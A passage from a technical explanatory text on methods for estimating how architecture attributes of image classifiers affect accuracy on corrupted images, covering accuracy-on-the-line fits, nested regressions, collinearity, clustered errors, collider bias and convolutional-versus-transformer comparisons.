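The method only works if clean accuracy predicts corrupted accuracy well. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested this with more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks. They used the probit transform, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function $\Phi$, which gives almost the same results as the logit. They measured the fit with $R^2$, the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for.

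For 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNetV2, the fit had an $R^2$ of 0.996. It was also close for some corruptions of the small CIFAR-10 images, with an $R^2$ of 0.990 for fog and 0.940 for brightness. In the fog test, Miller and colleagues varied a ResNet's depth from 18 to 101 layers, along with its learning rate, training time and number of training images. These changes moved the network along the fitted line but rarely off it, so a deeper ResNet did better on fog only to the extent that its clean accuracy was higher.

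A simple model shows how such a line can arise. Suppose there are two classes, whose images are points in a space of $d$ dimensions. The points of each class cluster around a centre, with the same spread $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier divides the space with a flat boundary. If the class centres lie at a distance $m$ from the boundary, the classifier's accuracy is $\Phi(m/\sigma)$, so

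$$\Phi^{-1}(A) = \frac{m}{\sigma}$$

Now suppose corruption multiplies the positions of the centres by $\alpha$ and the spread by $\gamma$, and also shifts the centres a distance $k$ in a random direction. Let $u$ be the part of that direction, between −1 and 1, that points straight away from the boundary. The new accuracy satisfies

$$\Phi^{-1}(C) = \frac{\alpha m + k u}{\gamma \sigma} = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(A) + \frac{k u}{\gamma\sigma}$$

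When the number of dimensions $d$ is large, a random direction is almost parallel to any given boundary, so $u$ is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ and the last term is close to zero. Every linear classifier then lies close to one line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$, however it was trained.

Two of the assumptions matter for corruption studies. The first is that training gave the classifier no information about the shift. Pretraining on other images may supply such information and lift a model above the line, so there is reason to hold training data fixed. The second is that corruption enlarges the spread by the same factor in every direction. Gaussian noise violates this because it adds equal variation in all directions, while natural images vary much more in some directions than in others. A classifier that relies on directions with little natural variation will lose more accuracy under noise than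 one that does not, even if the two are equally accurate on clean images.

Miller and colleagues tested this explanation on CIFAR-10. $R^2$ was 0.44 with ordinary Gaussian noise and rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the images. Each corruption also fits a line better on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, a difference they could not explain.

### Where clean accuracy predicts poorly

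Noise is part of a wider pattern. *Models Out Of Line* (Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2022) sorts the 15 corruptions by the fineness of the detail they alter. Brightness, contrast, fog, frost and snow mostly cause broad, gradual (low-frequency) changes across an image. The three kinds of noise change the finest (high-frequency) detail. Blur, pixelation, elastic distortion and JPEG compression fall in between.

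They then tested many pruned versions of three CIFAR-10 architectures, each with between 50% and 95% of its weights removed. For each architecture they fitted a line relating corrupted accuracy to clean accuracy. The table gives the average fit and slope over the three architectures.

| Corruption | Frequency | $R^2$, no augmentation | Slope, no augmentation | $R^2$, trained with Gaussian noise |
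|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Low | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Contrast | Low | 0.87 | 1.01 | 0.54 |
| Defocus blur | Middle | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Pixelation | Middle | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Gaussian noise | High | 0.23 | −1.11 | 0.94 |
| Impulse noise | High | 0.32 | −0.64 | 0.67 |

For networks trained without augmentation, clean accuracy predicts accuracy under brightness changes almost perfectly and accuracy under noise very poorly. The slopes for noise are negative, so versions of a network that do better on clean images tend to do worse on noisy ones. When networks are trained with Gaussian noise, their accuracy under that noise is closely and positively related to clean accuracy. A line fitted to models trained one way may therefore be wrong for models trained another way.

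$R^2$ can be low simply because the models are all about equally accurate on clean images, so clean accuracy varies too little to explain much. The pruned versions of one network probably differ less in clean accuracy than the models in Miller and colleagues' study, which ranged from simple classifiers on raw pixels to strong neural networks. This narrower range could weaken the fit, but it would not by itself make the slope negative.

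The relation between clean and corrupted accuracy is closer on ImageNet-C, though still far from exact. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues tested 28 standard ImageNet networks and five with robust training. The $R^2$ with clean accuracy was 0.60 for contrast, 0.81 for defocus blur and 0.65 for Gaussian noise, compared with 1.00 for ImageNetV2. The five robust networks must account for some of the scatter, since their training was meant specifically to raise corrupted accuracy.

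One measure of a network's behaviour was a better predictor than clean accuracy. An image can be broken down into wave patterns of different frequencies, each with its own strength, or amplitude. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues gradually replaced the amplitudes of one photograph with those of another, which changes its overall look but leaves the objects recognizable, and recorded how far they could go before the network changed its label. For Gaussian noise, this distance gave an $R^2$ of 0.93 across the same 33 networks. Most of the variation that clean accuracy leaves unexplained is therefore systematic, and design attributes could explain it. But the distance is itself a kind of robustness score, so it does not identify which attributes are responsible.

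The researchers also tested 33 models made by blending the original and fine-tuned weights of three vision transformers from CLIP, OpenAI's system trained on web images and captions. For Gaussian noise, the line for these models had a slope of 0.80, compared with 1.73 for the other 33 networks. A single line through both groups would fit neither well, and a model's residual would depend partly on its position along the line.

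Clean and shifted accuracy can be negatively correlated. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that this can happen when the data are noisy and the inputs contain many irrelevant features. They proved that, for linear classifiers, these two conditions can lead to a large error on shifted data.

A study of design attributes should fit a separate line from clean accuracy to corrupted accuracy for each corruption type and report how well each line fits. When $R^2$ is low, adjusting for clean accuracy achieves little because the residuals are not much different from plain corrupted accuracy.

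### Nested regressions

Comparing the average residuals of two architecture families is simple, but it can understate the difference between them. If one family is also more accurate on clean images, the slope of the fitted line will already have absorbed part of the family's advantage. Putting clean accuracy and the attribute into the same regression avoids this, although adjusting for accuracy can cause a bias of its own when the attribute affects accuracy. For ImageNet-C, such a regression could take the form

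$$\operatorname{logit}(C) = a + b\,\operatorname{logit}(A) + c\,\ln(P) + \sum_{j} g_j F_j + \varepsilon$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters (learned weights), $F_j$ is 1 if the model belongs to family $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon$ is the part left unexplained. One family serves as the reference and has no term of its own, so seven families need six terms.

The researcher fits this in stages, first with clean accuracy alone, then with parameter count added, then with family added. Regressions like these are called nested because each contains all the terms of the one before. $R^2$ never falls when terms are added, even meaningless ones, so a rise does not prove that the new terms matter. The partial F-test compares the rise with what chance would produce:

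$$F = \frac{(R^2_{\text{full}} - R^2_{\text{reduced}})/q}{(1 - R^2_{\text{full}})/(n - k)}$$

Here $q$ is the number of added terms, $n$ the number of models and $k$ the number of coefficients in the larger regression, including the intercept. If the added terms are irrelevant, $F$ is usually near 1. The p-value is the probability, in that case, of an $F$ at least as large as the one observed.

### A test on 20 models

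*Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance* (Kirupakaran, 2026) applies this method to image size, which is not one of the ImageNet-C corruptions. It covers 20 networks from seven families, all trained on ImageNet-1k.

| Family | Networks |
|---|---|
| ResNet | 5 |
| EfficientNet | 5 |
| DenseNet | 3 |
| ConvNeXt | 3 |
| MobileNet | 2 |
| Swin Transformer | 1 |
| Vision transformer | 1 |

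Kirupakaran shrank the test images step by step and recorded each network's characteristic scale, the smallest fraction of the original image size at which the network keeps a fixed share of its clean accuracy. A network with a characteristic scale of 0.6 tolerates more shrinking than one with 0.7.

The characteristic scale $S$ fell as clean accuracy $A$ rose, following the line $S = 1.639 - 1.282A$, which gives a scale of 0.74 for a network with 70% accuracy and 0.61 for one with 80%. $S$ is based on retained accuracy, which is already divided by clean accuracy, but its correlation with clean accuracy is still −0.89.

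| Terms in the regression | $R^2$ | Test of the added terms |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count alone | 0.373 | |
| Clean accuracy alone | 0.792 | |
| Clean accuracy and parameter count | 0.793 | p = 0.80 |
| With architecture family added | 0.859 | F = 0.863, p = 0.55 |

Parameter count alone seems to explain over a third of the variation in how well networks tolerate shrinking, but it adds almost nothing once the regression includes clean accuracy. Larger networks in this sample tolerate shrinking better, but they are also more accurate, and accuracy accounts for nearly all of the pattern.

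The last row needs more care. The published $F$ fits a regression that includes clean accuracy, parameter count and six family terms. With the intercept, that makes nine coefficients, so $n - k$ is 11:

$$F = \frac{(0.859 - 0.793)/6}{(1 - 0.859)/11} \approx 0.86$$

(The study's written equation for this step leaves out parameter count. Without it, $F$ would be about 0.95, which is no closer to significance.)

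Architecture family accounts for about 32% of the variation that accuracy and parameter count leave unexplained. In a sample this small, six irrelevant predictors would explain about 35% on average, so the study provides no evidence that family matters.

This result does not show that family is irrelevant, either. To reach the usual threshold of p = 0.05, family would have had to explain about 63% of the remaining variation, raising $R^2$ from 0.793 to about 0.92. If family really explained a third of that variation, a study with 20 models would miss the effect more often than not. With 200 independent models from the same seven families, explaining about 6% would be enough to reach the threshold. A real collection would need more than 200 models because near-duplicate checkpoints are not independent.

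Two of the families, the Swin Transformer and the vision transformer, also have only one member each. The regression can fit both models exactly by adjusting their family terms, so it cannot separate the effect of the family from that of the individual network. The evidence about families therefore comes from the other 18 models.

A positive residual in Kirupakaran's study means that a network is less tolerant than expected, but Kirupakaran interprets it as more tolerant when discussing individual networks. The residual is the observed characteristic scale minus the predicted one, and a larger characteristic scale means that a network needs larger images. Swin-T, which has the largest positive residual (+0.057), is therefore the least tolerant for its accuracy, and MobileNetV2 (−0.055) is the most tolerant. The error doesn't affect the F-test, because reversing every sign would leave $R^2$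 unchanged.

With the signs corrected, networks in the same family still have very different residuals. EfficientNet-B0 has a residual of −0.039 and EfficientNet-B1 has +0.040, while MobileNetV2 has −0.055 and MobileNetV3-Large has +0.038. These gaps are almost as large as the gap between the most and least tolerant networks in the whole sample, so a family average would describe its members poorly.

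## What a regression coefficient can and cannot mean

A regression like Kirupakaran's gives each attribute a coefficient. If the coefficient for layer normalization is +2, models with layer normalization score 2 points higher on corrupted images, on average, than models without it that have the same values for every other variable in the regression. The coefficient describes existing checkpoints, so it does not show that a developer who switched a network to layer normalization and retrained it would gain 2 points.

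That second quantity is a causal effect. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, define it using a description $\psi$ of everything that goes into a model, including its architecture, data, training settings and random seed. If $y(t)$ is the model's score after a change $t$ and $y(\varnothing)$ its score without the change, the effect is

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[y(t) \mid \psi] - \mathbb{E}[y(\varnothing) \mid \psi]$$

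For most public checkpoints, nobody has trained a counterpart that differs only in the attribute of interest. Researchers compare them with other models instead, and these usually differ in other ways too. König and colleagues give the example of calendar time. Newer model families need less computation to reach a given benchmark score, which could be due to better architectures, but their developers have also chosen training data that increasingly resembles the benchmarks. Similarly, layer normalization became common in image classifiers at about the same time as heavier augmentation and larger pretraining sets.

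### Collinearity

Most convolutional networks use batch normalization and most transformers use layer normalization. If there were no exceptions, a regression could not separate normalization type from architecture family. Adding 2 points to the coefficient for transformers and subtracting 2 from the one for layer normalization would leave every prediction unchanged.

A few exceptions make the separation possible but imprecise. To find out how imprecise, the researcher predicts the attribute from all the other variables in the regression and notes the share of its variation that they explain, $R_X^2$. The variance inflation factor is then

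$$\text{VIF} = \frac{1}{1 - R_X^2}$$

The standard error of a coefficient, which is the typical size of its chance error, grows by the square root of this factor.

Suppose a collection has 200 convolutional networks, three of them with layer normalization, and 200 transformers, two of them with batch normalization. Architecture family then explains 95% of the variation in normalization type. The variance inflation factor is 20, so the standard error of the normalization coefficient is about 4.5 times as large as if the two attributes were unrelated. These 400 models estimate the effect of normalization about as precisely as 20 models in which the attributes vary independently.

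Several well-known architectures break the usual pattern.

| Architecture | Main token mixer | Normalization |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | Convolution | Layer normalization |
| NFNet | Convolution | None (it rescales the weights instead) |
| BiT | Convolution | Group normalization (statistics from groups of channels within one image) |
| LeViT | Self-attention | Batch normalization |

These models are valuable to a study, but they are unusual in other ways too. ConvNeXt borrows a patch-like stem from transformers, and LeViT begins with several convolutional layers. The estimate for normalization depends heavily on such exceptions, so it may partly reflect their other features.

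Removing family from the regression would shrink the standard error, but the coefficient for normalization would include the effect of family. If too few models in a collection depart from the usual pairing of family and normalization, it is better to report one combined difference for the two attributes. A wide margin of error is not evidence that normalization has no effect.

### Dependence between checkpoints

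Ordinary standard errors assume that the unexplained parts of different models' scores are independent. Checkpoints of one architecture violate this assumption because they share features that the researcher has not recorded, and sometimes weights or a recipe as well. Let $m$ be the number of checkpoints in each group of relatives and $\rho$ the correlation between the unexplained parts of two scores in the same group. The design effect measures how much information the overlap costs:

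$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

With 1,000 checkpoints in groups of 10 and a within-group correlation of 0.8, the design effect is 8.2. The collection therefore carries as much information as about 122 independent models, and the correct standard errors are nearly three times the ordinary ones. Increasing the number of checkpoints for each of the same 100 architectures from 10 to 100, for 10,000 in all, would raise the equivalent number of independent models only to about 125.

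This formula applies to attributes that are the same throughout a group, as normalization type usually is. For attributes that vary within a group, such as input size, relatedness can help, because comparing models from the same group cancels out the features they share.

A study can have many data points but few networks. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained 64 networks and tested how well each one's internal features worked on eight other datasets, which gave 512 values. These datasets contained new kinds of pictures, not corruptions. To isolate the effect of augmentation, they formed 256 pairs of values that agreed on every other variable. In networks trained without augmentation, the final features kept 64% of the accuracy of the network's best layer, compared with 78% in networks trained with it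 (p < 0.001).

The 256 pairs of values come from only 32 pairs of networks. If results for the same networks on different datasets had a correlation of 0.5, the 256 pairs would provide about as much information as 57 independent pairs. The effect of augmentation is large enough that it would probably still be significant, but a smaller effect might not be.

Clustered standard errors correct for this kind of dependence. Let $x_i$ be the part of model $i$'s attribute that the other predictors do not explain, and $\hat\varepsilon_i$ the model's residual. The clustered estimate of the coefficient's variance is

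$$\widehat{V} = \frac{\sum_g \left(\sum_{i \in g} x_i \hat\varepsilon_i\right)^2}{\left(\sum_i x_i^2\right)^2}$$

where $g$ runs over the groups. The formula adds up the errors within each group before squaring them. If ten siblings all have $x_i = 1$ and a residual of 1, they contribute 100 to the numerator, whereas squaring their errors separately would give 10.

The researcher still has to decide what counts as a group. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue that clustering is appropriate if the sample contains only some of the groups in the population, or if the treatment tends to be the same within a group. Both conditions hold for normalization type, so a study of it should cluster at least by architecture. Clustering by family would also allow for dependence between architectures in the same family, but the standard error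 formula is unreliable with only seven or so families.

In leave-one-family-out testing, the researcher fits the regression to all families but one, predicts the scores of the omitted family, and repeats this for each family. If including depth improves these predictions, the association with depth extends beyond the families used to fit the regression. The test cannot assess the family coefficients, because each regression has no data on the family it predicts.

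Linguists have a similar problem because related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. *Phylogenetic typology* (2021) treats whole lineages, rather than single languages, as the data points in its cross-validation. Another common correction gives each family its own baseline, but *Computational Typology* (2025) warns that this captures only part of the dependence because it leaves out the relationships within a family. Family baselines would have the same limitation for classifiers, since two fine-tuned versions of one pretrained network are much more closely related than two transformers trained from scratch by different groups.

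### Mediation through clean accuracy

An attribute can improve a network's accuracy on corrupted images by making the network better at recognizing objects in general. Clean accuracy is then a mediator, a variable through which the attribute has part of its effect. Adjusting for clean accuracy removes that part from the attribute's coefficient.

Suppose an attribute raises clean accuracy by 2 points, each point of clean accuracy adds 1.2 points of accuracy on corrupted images, and the attribute has no other effect. Its total effect on corrupted accuracy is 2.4 points, but a regression that includes clean accuracy would give the attribute a coefficient of zero. A developer who read the zero as "no benefit" would reject a useful design. For this reason, the textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) advises against controlling for variables determined after the treatment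 when estimating a causal effect. Clean accuracy is such a variable because it depends on the choice of architecture.

Adjustment can reverse a result. Kim and colleagues compared two base-sized vision transformers that differ in patch size and were trained on ImageNet-1k with the same recipe tag.

| Patch side (pixels) | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy with noise (%) | Rank on clean images | Rank with noise | Rank difference |
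|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 79.15 | 62.21 | 862 | 487 | −375 |
| 32 | 74.90 | 58.44 | 1,075 | 569 | −506 |

The network with 16-pixel patches labels more of the noisy images correctly, but the one with 32-pixel patches has the better rank difference. The larger patches lower noisy accuracy by 3.77 points and clean accuracy by 4.25 points. The rank difference measures noisy performance relative to clean performance, so a loss in noisy accuracy counts less against a network when its clean accuracy also falls.

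The slope between the two accuracies determines how much of the loss in noisy accuracy to expect from the loss in clean accuracy. If a point of clean accuracy normally brings $c$ points of noisy accuracy, the direct effect of the larger patches is $-3.77 + 4.25c$. This is −0.4 points if $c$ is 0.8 and +1.3 if $c$ is 1.2. The sign changes at about 0.89, so a modest error in the slope could make a harmful attribute look helpful.

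### Bias from holding accuracy constant

The adjusted coefficient correctly measures an attribute's direct effect in the cases so far, but not when an unrecorded factor affects both clean and corrupted accuracy. The quality of the training recipe is probably one such factor.

Let $X$ be the attribute, $U$ the unrecorded quality of the recipe, $A$ clean accuracy and $R$ accuracy on corrupted images, so that a higher $R$ is better. Leaving out constants, suppose that

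$$A = aX + bU, \qquad R = cA + dX + eU$$

Here $d$ is the direct effect of the attribute and $e$ is the direct effect of the recipe. The researcher cannot see $U$, but the first equation implies that $U = (A - aX)/b$. Substituting this into the second gives

$$R = \left(c + \frac{e}{b}\right)A + \left(d - \frac{ea}{b}\right)X$$

A regression of $R$ on $A$ and $X$ therefore gives the attribute a coefficient of $d - ea/b$, not $d$. A larger sample would not remove the difference.

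In an example with no direct effect, $a = 2$, $b = 1$, $c = 1.2$, $d = 0$ and $e = 0.5$. The coefficient is $0 - 0.5 \times 2/1 = -1$. Four invented models that follow these equations show where the negative value comes from. The constants are 76 for clean accuracy and −40 for corrupted accuracy.

| Model | Has the attribute | Recipe quality $U$ | Clean accuracy (%) | Corrupted accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
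| P | No | 2 | 78 | 54.6 |
| Q | No | 4 | 80 | 58.0 |
| R | Yes | 2 | 80 | 57.0 |
| S | Yes | 4 | 82 | 60.4 |

With either recipe, the attribute raises corrupted accuracy by 2.4 points. But when models Q and R are compared at the same clean accuracy of 80%, R, which has the attribute, has 1 point lower corrupted accuracy. Q reached 80% without the attribute because it was trained with a better recipe, which also made it somewhat more robust. The regression treats this extra robustness as an effect of lacking the attribute.

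Leaving clean accuracy out of the regression would not be enough to estimate the attribute's total effect if models with the attribute also tend to have good recipes. For example, if the collection contained only models P and S, the simple difference between them would be 5.8 points, more than twice the attribute's total effect.

The bias can also go the other way. Adversarial training, for example, can lower clean accuracy while raising robustness, as it did for one of the ResNet-50s that Taori and colleagues tested. Then $b$ is negative and $e$ is positive, so the coefficient for an attribute that raises clean accuracy is too high.

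Real accuracies also depend on factors other than the attribute and the recipe. If these factors are independent of both and affect robustness only through clean accuracy, and if recipe quality is unrelated to the attribute, the bias shrinks to $-s\,ea/b$, where $s$ is the share of the remaining variation in clean accuracy that comes from recipe quality. If $s$ is one half, the coefficient in the example is −0.5.

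Clean accuracy is a collider because both the attribute and the recipe affect it. Controlling for a collider creates an association between its causes even if they were otherwise unrelated. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for physics education researchers, gives an example in which this changes a correct coefficient of 0.20 to −0.19.

In *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression*, Shimokawa (2025) proves a general result for linear models that includes the formula above. Here, the bias in the attribute's coefficient equals the bias in the clean-accuracy coefficient times the attribute's effect on clean accuracy, with the sign reversed. The clean-accuracy coefficient is 1.7 instead of 1.2, a bias of 0.5, and the attribute raises clean accuracy by 2 points, so the bias in the attribute's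 coefficient is again −1. If the researcher could record recipe quality, adding it to the regression would remove both biases, provided that clean accuracy still varied for some other reason.

The adjusted coefficient can still be useful for prediction. *Paradoxical Collider Effect in the Analysis of Non-Communicable Disease Epidemiological Data* (2018) points out that a predictive model may include a collider to improve its accuracy, although a model used to estimate a causal effect normally should not. Someone choosing between two finished checkpoints with 80% clean accuracy and unknown recipes should prefer the one without the attribute, but someone designing a new network should include the attribute.

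To find which attributes predict corruption error at equal clean accuracy and training data, researchers need coefficients adjusted for both. Claiming that an attribute causes robustness requires further assumptions. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) argues that researchers cannot choose control variables until they have specified the effect they want to estimate and the causal structure they assume. A study could therefore report the attribute's coefficient with and without controlling for clean accuracy, and state the assumptions under which each coefficient has a causal meaning.

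### Matched comparisons, retraining and recipe fixed effects

Three methods reduce these problems, at different costs.

| Method | Collinearity | Dependence | Conditioning bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched comparisons | Solved only where suitable pairs exist | Remains if pairs share models or weights | Avoided by matching on recipe instead of clean accuracy |
| Aligned retraining | Solved by training the missing combinations | Reduced, since each network has its own training run | Avoided by using one recipe and leaving out clean accuracy |
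| Recipe fixed effects | Remains | Reduced for models that share a recipe | Reduced if the recipe labels are accurate |

The networks with 16-pixel and 32-pixel patches are a matched pair, but one pair is weak evidence. Even the near-duplicate `augreg` and `augreg2` checkpoints described earlier differ by 3.3 points on noisy images, almost as much as the two networks with different patch sizes. Kim and colleagues list three more pairs of 224-pixel models with these patch sizes, and in all three the model with larger patches has lower accuracy on noisy images and a better rank difference. The pattern is therefore less likely to be an accident of training.

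Exact pairs are rare for larger differences such as architecture family. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 326 public models and matched 46 convolutional networks with 46 transformers. They excluded convolutional designs from before 2020, balanced the types of training, and required parameter counts within 1 million of each other. They still advise caution because they had less control in this comparison than in their others. Some models also appear more than once in a group because they were matched with several models in the other group. A significance test that counted each appearance as a separate model would understate the uncertainty.

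Aligned retraining means training every architecture on the same data with the same recipe, as the RobustART benchmark does. Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, show how far the results of aligned retraining can differ from those of a public collection. They tested more than 650 public models on four sets of natural variations, such as sketches and new photographs, rather than on corruptions. The collection had 385 convolutional networks and only 204 vision transformers, yet 60 of the top 100 models were transformers.

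Feuer and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer of similar size from scratch on the same images. With about 120,000 images, the ResNet averaged 42.4% on the four test sets and the transformer 25.6%. With about 2.4 million, the ResNet averaged 70.2% and the transformer 57.6%. They attribute the transformers' success in the public collection to newer designs and pretraining methods. One newer transformer, trained on the small dataset, reached 39.5%, close to the ResNet's 42.4%.

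A controlled result also holds only for the conditions of the experiment. When the same two architectures were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the ResNet scored 53.8% and the transformer 54.3%. Similarly, training settings developed for one architecture may handicap another. Tuning the settings separately for each network is fairer, but the training recipes are then no longer identical. Repeating the experiment with several recipes would show whether the ranking depends on the recipe, but would take considerable computation. Weight-sharing networks, which train many architectures inside one large network, need less computation, but the resulting models are again not independent of one another.

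Recipe fixed effects use the existing checkpoints but give each recipe its own constant in the regression. The attribute's coefficient then comes only from differences between models with the same recipe, so a recipe used for a single architecture provides no information about normalization or family. This method gives the correct total effect of 2.4 points for the four invented models when clean accuracy is left out. Estimating the direct effect would require models whose clean accuracy also varies for some other reason, because within each recipe it changes only with the attribute. The method also relies on recipe labels, and timm's tags identify only approximate families of settings.

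A regression with a separate constant for each recipe still estimates a single coefficient for the attribute, which assumes that its effect is the same everywhere. In public collections, relationships can differ sharply between groups of models. Across all 326 models, Hesse and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01) between retained accuracy on ImageNet-C and resistance to adversarial attacks. The correlation was positive among transformers and negative among convolutional networks, but the negative correlation appeared only in networks trained on ImageNet-1k. A researcher can allow for such differences by estimating a separate coefficient for each group, but each estimate then uses fewer models.

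## Architecture family, token mixer, hierarchy and normalization

Studies of architecture and corruption error usually compare convolutional networks with vision transformers. These families differ in token mixer, layout and type of normalization, and they tend to be trained on different data with different recipes. Any of these differences could cause a gap in corruption error between them.

### Family differences among 326 public models

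Hesse and colleagues measured nine qualities of each of their 326 models, including clean accuracy, resistance to adversarial attacks, parameter count and accuracy on ImageNet-C. Their corruption score is retained accuracy, averaged over all corruption types and severities. Across the collection, this score still rises with clean accuracy (rank correlation 0.62), so a fair comparison of families requires groups with equal clean accuracy.

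Most design choices can be tested by comparing a model with a direct counterpart, such as the same network trained on more data. A transformer has no such convolutional counterpart, so this comparison uses the looser matching rules described earlier. They produce two groups with 46 places each, and some models fill more than one place.

| Group average | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
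| Clean accuracy | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Retained accuracy on ImageNet-C | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Parameters (millions) | 40 | 40 |

By these averages, the convolutional networks label about 50% of corrupted images correctly and the transformers about 56%. The two groups have the same average clean accuracy, so it cannot explain the difference.

Hesse and colleagues conclude that transformers do better on almost all the qualities they measured. The matching is loose, as they warn, and the statistics also give reason for caution. They ran a t-test for each quality in each comparison, about 100 tests, and marked results at three thresholds, the loosest of which is p < 0.2. They mention no correction for the number of tests. If no design choice had any effect, about five results would fall below p = 0.05 by chance. About 40 do, including the difference on ImageNet-C, so most of them are probably real, but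 any single result is weaker evidence than its p-value suggests.

One of the convolutional scores is probably a measurement error. RegNetY-4GF has a clean accuracy of 0.79 but a retained accuracy of 0.02, so it labels fewer than 2% of corrupted images correctly. The next smaller and next larger networks in its series retain 0.55 and 0.57, and even AlexNet retains 0.34. A preprocessing error seems a more likely cause than the architecture. Each time this model is counted, it lowers the convolutional average by about 0.01, so correcting its score would narrow the 0.07 gap a little.

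The matching rules do not explicitly include training data. However, we can compare the families with data held fixed by using two other comparisons in the study, which concern the effect of data. These comparisons cover 14 convolutional networks and 16 transformers, each with one version trained on ImageNet-1k and another pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

| Training data | Convolutional: clean accuracy | Convolutional: retained accuracy | Transformers: clean accuracy | Transformers: retained accuracy |
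|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| ImageNet-21k | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.75 |

The transformers' lead is 0.02 with the smaller dataset and 0.04 with the larger one. With the smaller dataset, the convolutional networks are also a point more accurate on clean images. Taori and colleagues' figures imply that an extra point of clean accuracy near 81% normally raises retained accuracy by about 0.02. Adjusted for this, the lead is about 0.04 with both datasets, a little over half the lead in the main comparison. Some of it may come from model size, since the transformers average 85 million parameters and the convolutional networks 69 million.

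### Differences within the convolutional family

The individual scores show that the gap depends on which convolutional networks are in the group. All the models in the next table were trained on labeled ImageNet-1k images.

| Network | Token mixer | Layout | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNetY-3.2GF | Convolution | Hierarchical | 19 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
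| ConvNeXt-T | Convolution | Hierarchical | 29 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Swin-T | Self-attention | Hierarchical | 28 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| DeiT-S | Self-attention | Isotropic | 22 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| ConvNeXt-S | Convolution | Hierarchical | 50 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Swin-S | Self-attention | Hierarchical | 50 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| RegNetY-16GF | Convolution | Hierarchical | 84 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolution | Hierarchical | 89 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
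| Swin-B | Self-attention | Hierarchical | 88 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| ViT-B/16 | Self-attention | Isotropic | 87 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

RegNetY, a series of convolutional networks from 2020, retains much less accuracy than the transformers of similar size. ConvNeXt, from 2022, is almost level with Swin. RegNetY-16GF and ConvNeXt-B differ by 0.11, more than the two families differ in the matched comparison. ConvNeXt is more accurate on clean images, which would account for most of the 0.11 difference. Its developers also borrowed a training recipe and several design features from transformers, so these scores cannot show how much of the remainder is due to architecture.

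The family label therefore predicts retained accuracy in this collection even when clean accuracy and training data are held roughly equal. It predicts poorly for recent convolutional designs, and is almost no help in choosing between ConvNeXt and Swin.

### The opposite order under a single recipe

Retraining networks with a common recipe removes the training differences that affect public collections. In *Robust ART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) retrained 49 architectures from 15 series: 37 convolutional networks, 10 transformers and two MLP-Mixers, which pass information between patches with small fully connected networks. They trained every network on ImageNet-1k for 100 epochs (passes through the data), with the same learning-rate schedule, light augmentation (random cropping, mirroring and colour changes) and label smoothing. The main exception was the optimizer, the rule for updating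 the weights. The convolutional networks used SGD, but transformers fail to train properly with it, so they and the Mixers used AdamW and a lower learning rate.

For models of similar size, Tang and colleagues rank convolutional networks first on ImageNet-C, transformers second and MLP-Mixers third, the reverse of the order that Hesse and colleagues found. The five best networks on the benchmark are all convolutional: ResNeXt-101, WideResNet-101, ResNet-152, ResNet-101 and RepVGG-B3. But three of them are also among the five most accurate on clean images, so this ranking does not separate robustness from general accuracy.

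Tang and colleagues call their ImageNet-C score "1 − mCE", and their formula divides each error by AlexNet's, but the published scores fit plain average accuracy better. ResNet-50 scores 41.4, close to the 39% average accuracy implied by Hendrycks and Dietterich's results, whereas an mCE of 76.7 would give a score of about 23. The next table therefore treats the scores as accuracies and compares them with predictions from Taori and colleagues' line. These predictions are approximate because the line covers a slightly different set of corruptions.

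| Network | Recipe | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C score | Predicted from clean accuracy | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Shared | 76.3 | 41.4 | 44.9 | −3.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | Shared | 66.7 | 30.0 | 29.6 | +0.4 |
| Mixer-B/16 | Shared | 62.6 | 26.6 | 24.6 | +2.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | Developed for transformers | 75.1 | 41.5 | 42.7 | −1.2 |

With the shared recipe, ResNet-50 scores 11 points higher than the vision transformer on corrupted images. It is also almost 10 points more accurate on clean images, which is enough to account for the whole difference. The three networks rank in the opposite order by residual, so the convolutional lead in these examples disappears after adjusting for clean accuracy.

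The last row shows how much the shared training recipe lowers the transformer's scores. With heavier augmentation and other settings developed for transformers, the same architecture gains 8.4 points on clean images and 11.5 on corrupted ones, which brings it level with ResNet-50. Even adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, raises its corrupted score from 29.9 to 40.5. Tang and colleagues use this kind of sensitivity to training settings to explain why earlier studies disagreed. Many of those studies compared transformers trained with strong augmentation with convolutional networks trained without it.

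A public collection compares architectures together with the training recipes their developers chose, while RobustART compares them under one recipe that suits some much better than others. Neither provides good evidence that one family has a general advantage independent of clean accuracy and recipe.

### A benchmark of 35 backbones

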